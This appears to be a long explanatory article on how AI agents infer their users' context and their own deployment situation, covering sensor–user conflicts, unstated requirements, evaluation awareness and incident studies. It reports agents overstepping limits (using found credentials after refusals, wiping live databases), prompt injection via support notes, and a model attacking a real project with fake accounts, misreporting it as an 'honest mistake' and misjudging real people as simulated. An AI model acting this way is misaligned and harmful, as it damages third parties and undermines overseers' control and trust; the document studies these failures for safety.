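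| GPT-4o, with the profile | 92.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with the profile | 93.5% | 47.4% |
| ContextAgent, on a much smaller Qwen model | 89.4% | 45.9% |

A program that always offered help would have been right at most 68% of the time, and the models did much better than that. GPT-4o also gained almost nine points from the profile. A health-conscious diner may welcome advice about a menu that would annoy another diner, and common sense isn't enough to determine which of them is wearing the glasses.

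Most of these inputs were written descriptions, in which a person or another model had already picked out what mattered. On 300 situations with real video and sound, GPT-4o scored 89.0% on deciding whether to help but only 39.7% on tool details. Some information never reached the model that made the decision. For example, without special instructions, the video model described one user as sitting on the floor tying a shoe but didn't mention that they were in a gym.

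The scores also depend on annotators' opinions about when help would be welcome. In Fogarty and colleagues' study, strangers who watched administrators were poor judges of when to interrupt them, and the annotators may have been no better.

### Fewer rules, earlier in the chain

ContextAgent needed no hand-written rules for situations such as a missed bus. Yang and colleagues trained it on six kinds of scenario and tested it on three others, where it correctly judged whether to help in up to 90.9% of cases. This is good evidence that language models are less brittle than the old rule files, although the same process produced the training and test scenarios.

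Other systems still apply hand-written rules before calling the language model. *Context-Aware Intelligent Chatbot Framework Leveraging Mobile Sensing* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines 16 situations that a phone should detect, including naps, prolonged sitting and late-night overuse of apps. If someone spends more than two hours on social media between midnight and 6 a.m., the phone prompts GPT-4o to respond as a gentle, non-judgemental companion, perhaps with a breathing exercise or tips for getting ready to sleep.

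A nurse on a quiet night shift would trigger the same rule. GPT-4o could probably recognise the mistake if she had mentioned her job in a recent chat. Otherwise, it would mistakenly advise her to go to bed, though the advice would be kind and well written.

### What users leave unsaid

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to a simulated iPhone. Each request sounds simple but has unstated requirements that the agent can discover by checking the phone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's wireless earphones, one earbud each. The agent has to connect the earphones, combine the left and right channels so that both people hear everything, and correct a balance setting that makes one side louder.

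GPT-5 did all of this and restarted the podcast. But across 11 models, 89% of attempts combined the channels and only 11% also corrected the balance.

An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios and met an average of 72.7% of requirements per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%. Newer versions didn't always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, but GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%.

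Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios on which at least one leading model failed and at least one succeeded, and the agents could not ask the user anything, so these scores don't mean that agents fail half of ordinary requests. The individual failures are more informative. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on the phone's captions, although the sound was going to an Apple TV in the lecture room, which has its own caption settings. A single check would have revealed where the sound was going. The models presumably knew that captions belong on the screen people are watching, but they didn't find out which screen that was.

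Later tests on newer models found the same weakness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built 64 software and research tasks in which the user understands only part of the problem. For example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show most timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asks will charge customers twice.

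Each task has five requirements. The short instructions never cover more than two, but the agent can discover the rest from the project's code, records and test runs. The table shows how often four of the models met all five:

| Model | Full instructions | Short instructions | Short instructions, after up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
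| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

Between attempts, a simulated user complained about one visible consequence, such as a double charge. The models also had instructions to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed and to inspect the project themselves. Asking three models to write a plan first did not raise any of their success rates.

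Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 72 to poor use of evidence. In 25, the agent made up a rule even though the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent ran a test whose output showed the problem but never fixed it.

Agents did better on software tasks, where a missed requirement often shows up when the program runs. On research tasks, a bad choice of range or control causes no error, so the agent has to notice it in the records.

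### Facts that only the user has

Even if agents made better use of the available evidence, they would still miss some of what users need. Liu and colleagues also analysed 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Users later added useful requirements, 52% of which the agent could have inferred from the project itself. The other 48% presumably had to come from the user.

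*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone on tasks with missing details. An agent can infer some of these details from the user's past activity, but it can learn others only by asking. Past orders may show which pizza someone likes, but not how many friends are coming tonight. A more capable model won't know the number of friends either, unless it works out that it needs to ask.

*AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when users left the limits on a task unclear, and that they complied with those limits less well. It advises users to specify in advance which data an agent may open and which changes need approval. This makes users responsible again for describing the situation, which they did badly when they had to remember to change their phones' ringer settings.

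Asking early is not enough either. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy when the request left at most one requirement implied, but 27.2% when it left three or more implied. GPT-5.4 asked the user a question almost immediately in every task, while Claude Opus and two other models searched for longer and asked in only 10% to 20% of tasks. The models that asked early did no better on implied requirements, perhaps because it is hard to know what to ask before looking at the products.

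### When a sensor and a user disagree

Engineers who combined a badge with a diary had to decide how much weight to give each. A language model can produce an answer from both as text without anyone setting the weights. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested how models weigh sensor readings against users' statements. In one case, a watch's motion readings indicate walking, but its wearer claims to be sitting at a desk, and the model has to choose the activity from four options. The researchers generated the readings from known activities, so in every case the sensor is right and the user is wrong.

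They tested four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They gave each model 144 conflicts about activities, for a total of 576 cases. According to the paper's text, the models followed the user 88.8% to 100% of the time, although the lowest figure in its results table is 90.0%. No model chose the sensor's answer in more than 1.6% of cases on either activity dataset, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

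The format of the readings made a large difference. The researchers also tested 48 conflicts about smart homes and 60 about health, with these results for the smallest and largest models:

| Readings | Example | 4 billion parameters: followed sensor / user | 35 billion parameters: followed sensor / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement statistics | "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801" | 0% / 100% | 0% / 98.8% |
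| Smart-home log | A motion sensor named "Kitchen" switches on | 10.4% / 89.6% | 37.5% / 62.5% |
| Labelled health data | "Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm" | 55.0% / 15.0% | 51.7% / 10.0% |

A resting heart rate of 95 in someone whose usual rate is 65 has an obvious meaning to anyone who has read about health, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. An average acceleration of 0.2801 along one axis means little without the other readings and some practice in interpreting them. The user's claim, by contrast, contains one of the possible answers in plain English.

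The other two models followed the user much less often, but that alone didn't lead them to the right answer. Instead of relying on the health sensors, Llama-3.1-8B chose an answer that neither source supported in 83.3% of health cases, and GLM-4-9B did so in 75.0%.

The three sets of cases also differ in subject, so the table can't isolate the effect of format. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the same readings as descriptions in words. Llama's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 15.5% across all the cases, while the smallest model stayed at 15.1%. Format clearly mattered for Llama, but both models still got most cases wrong.

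### What happens inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also measured how the readings affected the models' internal calculations. Just before a model answers, it represents the question and its context as a vector, a list of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers in these models. The vector's direction determines which of the four answers gets the highest score. Adding sensor data or a user's claim shifts the vector, but only shifts in a few directions affect which answer the model chooses.

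They call the relevant share the context integration ratio, or CIR:

CIR = size of the part of the shift that affects the answers ÷ size of the whole shift

The calculation leaves out any part of the shift that only makes the vector longer or shorter. With a vector of 4,096 numbers and four possible answers, a random shift would have a CIR of about √(4 ÷ 4,095), or 0.031. On the activity cases, Llama's CIR was 0.027 for sensor data and about 0.067 for the user's claim. Most of the shift caused by the sensor data was therefore in directions that didn't affect the answer.

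Even without a conflicting claim, the two models used to test the correction chose the right answer from sensor data only 28.6% to 40.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. This suggests that "trust" is a misleading word for what the models did, since they may have followed the claim because they couldn't interpret the sensor data, not because they judged it unreliable.

Flattery does not fully explain why the model follows the user. Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences, which can teach the chatbots to agree with users. The version of Llama in this study had not gone through that training, but it still followed the user in about 90% of activity cases.

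The proposed correction weakens the influence of the context in selected layers of the model. It raised accuracy on activities from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%. Since guessing would score 25%, the correction seems mostly to have stopped the models from following the user, without enabling them to use the sensor. It also lowered their accuracy on sensor data alone to 23.0–29.0%.

Another intervention, which pushed the vector directly towards the sensor's answer, reversed 80.2% of wrong decisions, while random pushes reversed none. But the researchers needed the right answer to calculate the push, so the intervention tests their account of the mechanism and isn't a usable repair.

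### Would a stronger model do better?

The study provides little evidence about how the best models would behave. Its largest model uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Few engineers would give any language model 14 raw movement statistics when a small program could first classify them as "walking". Real users may also be right to contradict their sensors. For example, someone who left their phone on the kitchen table while mowing the lawn should be able to correct the step counter.

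Larger models can make some use of numbers from sensors. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 questions about the health records of 200 real people, with up to 500 days of measurements per person and ten possible answers per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.9% correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 51.2%. Rearranging the same numbers in other text formats changed GPT-5.4's score by little more than one point, but letting it write and run Python programs to analyse the data raised its score to 71.3%.

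A model's general knowledge can also hide its failure to use the data. Some questions asked how strongly two measurements were linked. GPT-5.4 was right 63.2% of the time about pairs with an obvious connection, such as steps and calories burned through activity. It was right only 15.0% of the time about equally strong links that it had to find in the person's own records, such as between resting heart rate and stress. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.2% and 94.2%, so not all large models have this weakness.

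Lee and colleagues did not include conflicts between sources, but other studies offer some evidence. In 10 of the 100 failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent acted on the owner's mistaken belief although the project's records contradicted it. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found a different bias in mathematics. When a model's reasoning conflicted with a tool's result, the model kept to its own reasoning more than half the time. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will favour the user, the tool or its own reasoning.

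Setting the weights explicitly helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) used Bayes' rule to combine camera observations with a verbal description of where an object was. When general-purpose models converted the description into probabilities, they were so overconfident that the system would have done better to ignore the description. In 38.6% to 52.3% of trials, the system assigned the object's true position less probability than a uniform guess would have. With a model that estimated its own uncertainty well, this happened in 4.5% of trials.

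Even with an accurate model, someone has to decide which source it should trust when sources conflict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a health monitor might rely on its heart sensor to detect an irregular heartbeat but on the patient to report how hard a walk felt. A designer can write that priority down and test whether the model follows it, which is safer than letting the priority depend on how each source is worded.

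With language models, fewer failures come from a lack of common sense or the need for a rule for every case, but systems still fail when they lack a fact or when nobody has specified how much each signal should count. If Tom's rental car ran on a language model with readings from the engine, the doors and the driver's seat, it would probably stay unlocked while he bought his newspaper, without a rule for that case. Without the seat sensor, it could reasonably make the same mistake as the old car. If Tom had left his phone on the passenger seat, somebody would still have to decide whether the empty driver's seat should count for more than the phone, which suggests he is in the car.

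## How does an AI agent learn what situation it is in?

Tom's car had to detect where Tom was, but its makers had already settled whether Tom was real and whose orders the car should follow when they built it. Similarly, the Active Badge system had to locate Roy Want, but its engineers had already decided that it would serve the receptionist and could only update a screen.

An AI agent has to find out about its own situation as well as its user's. The same language model may be helping a student, paying a company's invoices and taking a safety test at the same moment, and the model itself is identical in all three cases. An agent's deployment situation is the set of facts about its use: whom it acts for, what it is allowed to do, what the date is, whether the systems and people it deals with are real, and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

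Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that a language model keeps no record between calls, so the surrounding software has to resend the history as text. The model also receives descriptions of things instead of sensing them. If the text omits or alters part of the history, the agent may lose or reverse its earlier decisions.

### Where the facts come from

| Fact | Usual source | How it can mislead |
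|---|---|---|
| **For whom it acts** | System prompt, user's messages | A file contains text that poses as an instruction from the user |
| **What it may do** | System prompt, user, refusals from tools | A password works although nobody meant the agent to use it |
| **The date** | System prompt, or a clock that it reads with a tool | Nobody supplies it, and the model's training data ended months earlier |
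| **Whether systems and people are real** | Names, tool results, memory, summaries of earlier work | A name is out of date, or a summary repeats a wrong guess |
| **Who bears the consequences** | Often nobody states it | The people affected never appear in the text |

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested how easily an agent can take orders from the wrong source. They asked small open models to summarise recent support notes from an invented online shop, one of which contained an instruction to delete data. When the shop ran on PostgreSQL, a common database program, agents followed the instruction and destroyed order records in 11 of 36 runs.

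Permissions are confusing because an agent often has the technical access to do things it isn't authorized to do. Kaya and colleagues describe a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent at a company called PocketOS ran into a mismatched password while working on a test system. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file that gave far more access than the task needed, and used it to delete the storage that held the live database and some of its backups.

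In an experiment, Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with restricted permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 runs, mostly after the database had refused a command. In most runs, the agents had no reason to open that table. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw the password in 70 runs and used it in 20 of them.

Even a correct date can mislead a model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 whether the maintainer of a small software project was a real person. The maintainer was real, and the model had attacked the project during an AISI security test in July 2026. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, though it had come into use that June. Presumably most of its training text was older, so the true date looked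 like the future.

Long tasks add another source of error. When an agent's context window fills up, software replaces the full history with a compaction summary, which the model usually writes itself. The summary from the July test used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, so the agent's guess that they were simulated was now recorded as fact. The agent no longer had the original text on which it had based that guess.

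Other records are accurate when written but later become outdated. In February 2026, a coding agent was moving servers for DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. It used Terraform, a tool that keeps a file listing which servers and databases exist. The agent ran a command to destroy everything on the list, but the file was out of date, and the command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from a copy that the agent could not reach.

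An action often affects people nobody has mentioned. Kaya and colleagues told agents that a disk was 95% full and asked them to free up space. Agents with unrestricted permissions destroyed protected records in the backup copy of the orders table in 72 runs and protected records in the audit log in 53 runs. Nobody in the conversation needed either file that day, but an accountant might have needed the log months later.

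### Is this database a test copy?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clear out "staging", a copy of the company's systems used for testing. Customers use the live version, called "production". The agent finds a password in a configuration file, connects to a database, and sees tables of customers, orders and payments. Before deleting anything, it has to decide whether the database belongs to staging or production.

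| What the agent finds | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Realistic names, addresses and orders | Fits both, since teams often fill a test copy with live data |
| Millions of rows | Fits both, for the same reason |
| The password works | Fits both |
| The user said "staging" | Shows which database the user wants cleared, not which one this is |
| The server's name contains "stg" | Favours a test copy, unless someone has since put the server to another use |
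| New orders keep arriving from other connections | Strongly favours production |
| The database exchanges data with a payment company's live service | Strongly favours production |

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) supports this division. It describes a case in which an agent could match production's data volume on a local machine, but could not reproduce the many simultaneous users or the connections to outside systems. The test system also ran an older version of the software. The two databases could look the same in their contents but differed in what was happening to them.

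Bayes' rule shows how much each finding should count. To use invented figures, suppose one in ten of the databases the agent meets this way is live, so the odds are 1 to 9. Realistic customer names are about equally common in live and non-live databases, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves the chance at about 10%. Realistic addresses, phone numbers and order histories don't help either, because whoever copied the names copied those too.

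Now suppose the agent checks for orders from the last minute. It would find some in 90% of live databases and in 3% of test copies, where an automated test might be creating them. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.03 = 30, and the chance that the database is live rises to 77%. If the agent finds no new orders, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.97, and the chance falls to about 1%.

That is still too high for the agent to delete everything. If wiping live data does 1,000 times as much harm as clearing a test copy does good, Horvitz's rule requires a probability of at least 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9%, that this is the test copy. The agent has reached only 98.9%, so it needs better evidence or should ask.

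The agents that Kaya and colleagues tested were much less careful. One of the databases, Valkey, keeps data in numbered sections, and every connection starts in section 0. The agents had a note in their context window that correctly listed production as section 0 and staging as section 1. When the task was to clean up or reset staging, they destroyed production data in 42 of 72 runs. In 23 runs, the agent didn't apply the note to its own connection and gave a command that empties the current section without first switching to section 1.

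These models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the experimenters had chosen a layout that made the mistake easy. A stronger model would probably remember to switch sections, but it would not necessarily do better when the evidence is ambiguous, as Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer show.

In 90% of those answers, Mythos 5 treated the project's CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, as a sign that an AI was playing the maintainer. But human developers who use such an agent write these files too. In 49% of the answers, the model cited the maintainer's invitation to contribute, which is just as common in real projects. In 34%, it argued circularly that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it.

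An agent can reason well and still be misled by a false tool result. In a later series of tests, Järviniemi and colleagues had another model invent the results of Mythos 5's commands. In one run, Mythos 5 examined the certificate that proves a website's identity, reasoned that no test could have a genuine certificate for the code-sharing site GitHub, and concluded that it had reached the real GitHub. The argument was sensible, but the certificate was text that the other model had made up.

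### How well can models tell a test from real use?

Researchers have mostly studied one part of the deployment situation, which is whether the model is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is in a test. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

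In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without asking the model about each prompt. They showed it pairs of texts in which an assistant was asked whether it was being evaluated and answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They took the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two answers as a direction, called a linear probe. They could then score any new prompt by how far its vectors pointed in that direction.

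The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for sorting by prompt length and 0.598 for counting special characters, so it used more than these surface features. But the researchers chose the best of the model's 80 layers using the same data on which they reported the score, which may have raised it somewhat.

They also applied the probe to four sets of prompts from tests of deception. It classed as test-like 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94.2% of those about deliberate underperformance, 80.6% of the role-playing prompts, and 37.0% of a set of short, plausible situations. It also misclassified some real conversations, such as when a user asked a maths question that resembled a benchmark. The probe shows that the model contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model uses it.

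Models rarely mention the distinction between evaluation and deployment unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar internal signal in six models, with AUROCs above 0.7, but at least 93.9% of their outputs didn't mention any awareness of being evaluated. A model may therefore recognise more than its output shows.

Asking models directly gives something closer to an upper bound. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The results also depended on which model had written the replies in the transcripts. In a separate comparison, six models judged real conversations involving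 each of the six, and all rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

Even at an AUROC of 0.89, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones, as they did for the drowsiness detector, because most of a model's work is not a test. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a detector flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations (an AUROC of about 0.88), only about one flag in 250 would be right.

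Long simulated tests are easier to recognise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a transcript of a simulated test and one of real use, and asked which was more realistic. The models would pick the test half the time if they couldn't tell the two apart, but they picked it in 14% of pairs for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The real transcripts were ordinary chatbot conversations, so some of the difference may have come from the type of task.

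The latest figures on how often models say, while working, that they are being tested or given fabricated results vary widely with the setting. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that runs from chat to robot control, examined 2,326 runs of hazardous tasks and found evaluation awareness in 299 to 365 of them, depending on how the model's reasoning was labelled. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed it in few or none of their runs. In simulated security tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, however, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models.

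These results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. *SayDo* does not count simulation awareness, a remark that the surroundings are simulated, as suspicion of being tested. *Trilemma* (2026) also separates the two. Some agents in its experiment treated their environment as simulated, mostly because the clock advanced with each tool call, but they never treated the situation as built for them. An agent can also do real work in a simulated environment, such as a developer's sandbox.

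*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly recognized fabricated results and pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation. All the other models in the security tests said more often that the simulated services were real than that they were simulated. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use, and presumably most of those cases were mistakes.

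Telling a model its situation does not always work. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told models in the system prompt that they were deployed, but the models still answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with citations and technical vocabulary, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. For three models, the versions that reason at length before answering gave that answer 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points more often than the ordinary versions.

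The models were in an experiment, so "evaluation" was the right answer and the system prompt was false. The study therefore shows that an unsupported statement isn't enough to convince a model, but not that models wrongly reject true statements. The writing style was also weak evidence, because AI researchers use chatbots for ordinary work too.

### Ways to inform an agent

An operator can write the facts into the context window. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by correcting the misleading words in Mythos 5's compaction summary. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task in a simulation, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16.

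The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. The explicit rule worked far better than the facts from which the model could have inferred it. The rule still failed in three runs, and written rules have also failed outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a media and events business for software founders, reported that an agent from Replit had deleted his application's live database during a declared freeze on changes.

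Labels for source and age, like the quality-of-context metadata in older systems, could have helped with the summary that called real people "sim". A label such as "agent's own guess, three hours ago" gives the agent a reason to check a claim that it could otherwise mistake for a statement from the operator. The idea is plausible and easy to implement, but none of the experiments above varied such labels, so we don't know how much they would improve an agent's beliefs.

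Developers have tested ways to authenticate instructions much more thoroughly. They train models to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt outranks the user and text in a downloaded file has no authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. It also resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it through third-party text, up from 96.23%. At that rate, about two in 1,000 such attempts would still succeed.

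This ranking applies to orders, but a false statement may not contain one. If the agent reads in a file that "this server is a test copy", it can't ignore the sentence just because of its source, since it learns most of what it knows about servers from files. Authentication also proves only who made a statement, and a developer authorized to give orders can still be wrong about which database is live.

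An agent can check some facts itself by reading data without changing it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers of permissions. An agent may inspect files and logs freely, make changes inside an isolated workspace, and use credentials or destructive commands only after a person approves. In the database example, the lowest tier would allow the agent to look for recent orders.

Such checks need tools that report errors. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports that its test system at first returned an empty result, not an error, when an agent used unsupported query syntax. An agent that used the wrong syntax to ask for orders from the last minute would have found none, and might have concluded that a busy production database was an idle copy. The system also ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled a field in a filter got the entire database back. The researchers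 discarded or invalidated 51 runs because of faults like these.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) tested agents that stop when they lack authorisation, when the target is ambiguous, or when they haven't verified the state of a system. The agents' checkpoints stopped sensitive operations without blocking every tool call. The simulated company had two production servers and one staging server, each correctly labelled in a register. The setup is a fair test of whether an agent pauses before a dangerous command, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if the register were wrong.

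Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the damage when its beliefs are wrong. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, the number of Valkey runs that lost original records fell from 48 of 432 to none when agents were denied the commands that wipe whole sections of the database. On PostgreSQL the number stayed at 21 of 432, because the restricted agents could still delete rows, as many legitimate tasks require. Agents did not always treat a refusal as a warning. In the disk-space task, PostgreSQL agents whose command to empty or drop a table had failed went on to delete rows from the same table in 6 of 36 runs.

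An agent should clearly ask a person when a mistake would be irreversible and the remaining evidence fits both possibilities. The developer in the example could probably say within seconds which database the password opens. But the agent first has to realise that it doesn't know, and the agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked. The answer helps most if it adds new information. The developer can settle the question by checking the company's hosting account, but just repeating the server's name adds little.

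### When the statement may be part of a test

An AI agent learns little from being told that a situation is real if testers say the same thing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" as cues that experimenters add before prompts to suggest real use. A model trained on text that describes such experiments has a reason to doubt those sentences.

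Even a true statement can be evidence for a false conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers include a sentence of this kind in 80% of tests, while companies include it in 5% of real uses because they rarely think to. The sentence is then 16 times as common in tests. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, a model given the sentence should still put the chance of a test at 1.6%. If half the tasks of a certain kind are tests, as might be true of hacking exercises, the chance rises to 94%.

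Models seem to give such statements some weight. In the experiment by Baek and colleagues, the system prompt with a claim of real use produced the lowest rate of "evaluation" answers, although the rate stayed well above zero. None of these studies measured whether more false statements in tests make models give less weight to true ones later. The worry is reasonable because developers train new models partly on text about how people tested the old ones.

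Testers could make the test more realistic instead of making the explicit claim. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the model under test criticise each simulated message before the simulator sent it. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the simulated test as the more realistic transcript in 26% of pairs, up from 10%. This avoids the false statement, but it also makes it harder for an agent to tell from ordinary details whether a situation is real.

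Developers could instead reserve a signed statement for real use and never include it in a test. The statement would stay credible, but an agent could then recognize every test by the statement's absence. Narrower statements avoid some of this difficulty. An agent told "This database holds live orders, and Alice has to approve deletions" doesn't have to accept that its whole situation is real. It can check these claims by looking for recent orders and asking Alice.

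## What happens when an agent misjudges its situation?

During AISI's security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by real people and described those people as simulated. A missing fact may be enough to explain why an agent wipes a live database by mistake, but it explains this case less well.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag challenge with seven models. In the challenge, an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour to measure the most the models could do.

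In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and searched the site for a project whose software the machine might be downloading (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It chose a project belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test.

Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again.

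The maintainer refused the change. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several attempts failed only narrowly, because people were alert.

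One agent also left public messages on GitHub telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and followed these instructions, so their understanding of the situation came partly from an agent that had already misjudged it.

AISI accepts some of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, which made the challenge close to impossible within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed to be told. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

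### Changing the evidence

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the compaction summary that the model would have had just before it submitted the malicious code. One of their 16 clarifications stated that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Another stated that nothing in the test network used the project's software, so the attack couldn't reach the flag. Others stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people.

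They used each edited summary in two ways. In the first, Mythos 5 resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In the second, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. They ran the resumed task 25 times for each number of clarifications (0, 2, 4, and so on up to 16), or 225 runs per model.

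About four clarifications corrected most of Mythos 5's answers, but even all 16 did not stop the attack. An explicit prohibition, which also told the model to undo what it had already done, failed in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

The resumed runs support only limited conclusions. The edited summary still listed the next steps of the attack, so it gave the model conflicting guidance. An operator would also normally put a prohibition in the system prompt, where it should carry more weight. And each run began with the attack already under way, so the experiment tested only whether the model would stop it. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

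None of this fully explains the gap between the model's answers and its actions, because it had the same summary in both cases.

### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

Mythos 5's main argument that the maintainer was simulated was that the project had a CLAUDE.md file, but real developers also write these files. The argument would be weak even if the file were much stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of the projects the model's search could have found was planted for the test, and that planted projects were ten times as likely as real ones to have the file. The chance that this project was planted would still be only about 1%.

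Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. In 21% of its answers, Mythos 5 mentioned that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but a match was guaranteed because it had found the project by searching for that theme. In a few answers, it took independent sources' agreement about dates as the mark of an elaborate simulation, although one would expect such agreement on the real internet.

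All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. This imbalance is less suspicious than it sounds, because the maintainer was in fact real and people tend to overlook poor arguments for true conclusions.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic examined the AISI runs separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Constantin quotes its verdict, "a serious failure of alignment". According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic also found that in six of the eight other runs it studied, Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password.

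By then the company had similar incidents of its own to explain. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other people's systems during security exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic studied three of the cases closely, and the models had misjudged their situation in different ways:

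| Model | Its mistake | What affected its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Called the internet simulated despite strong evidence that it was real | Only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
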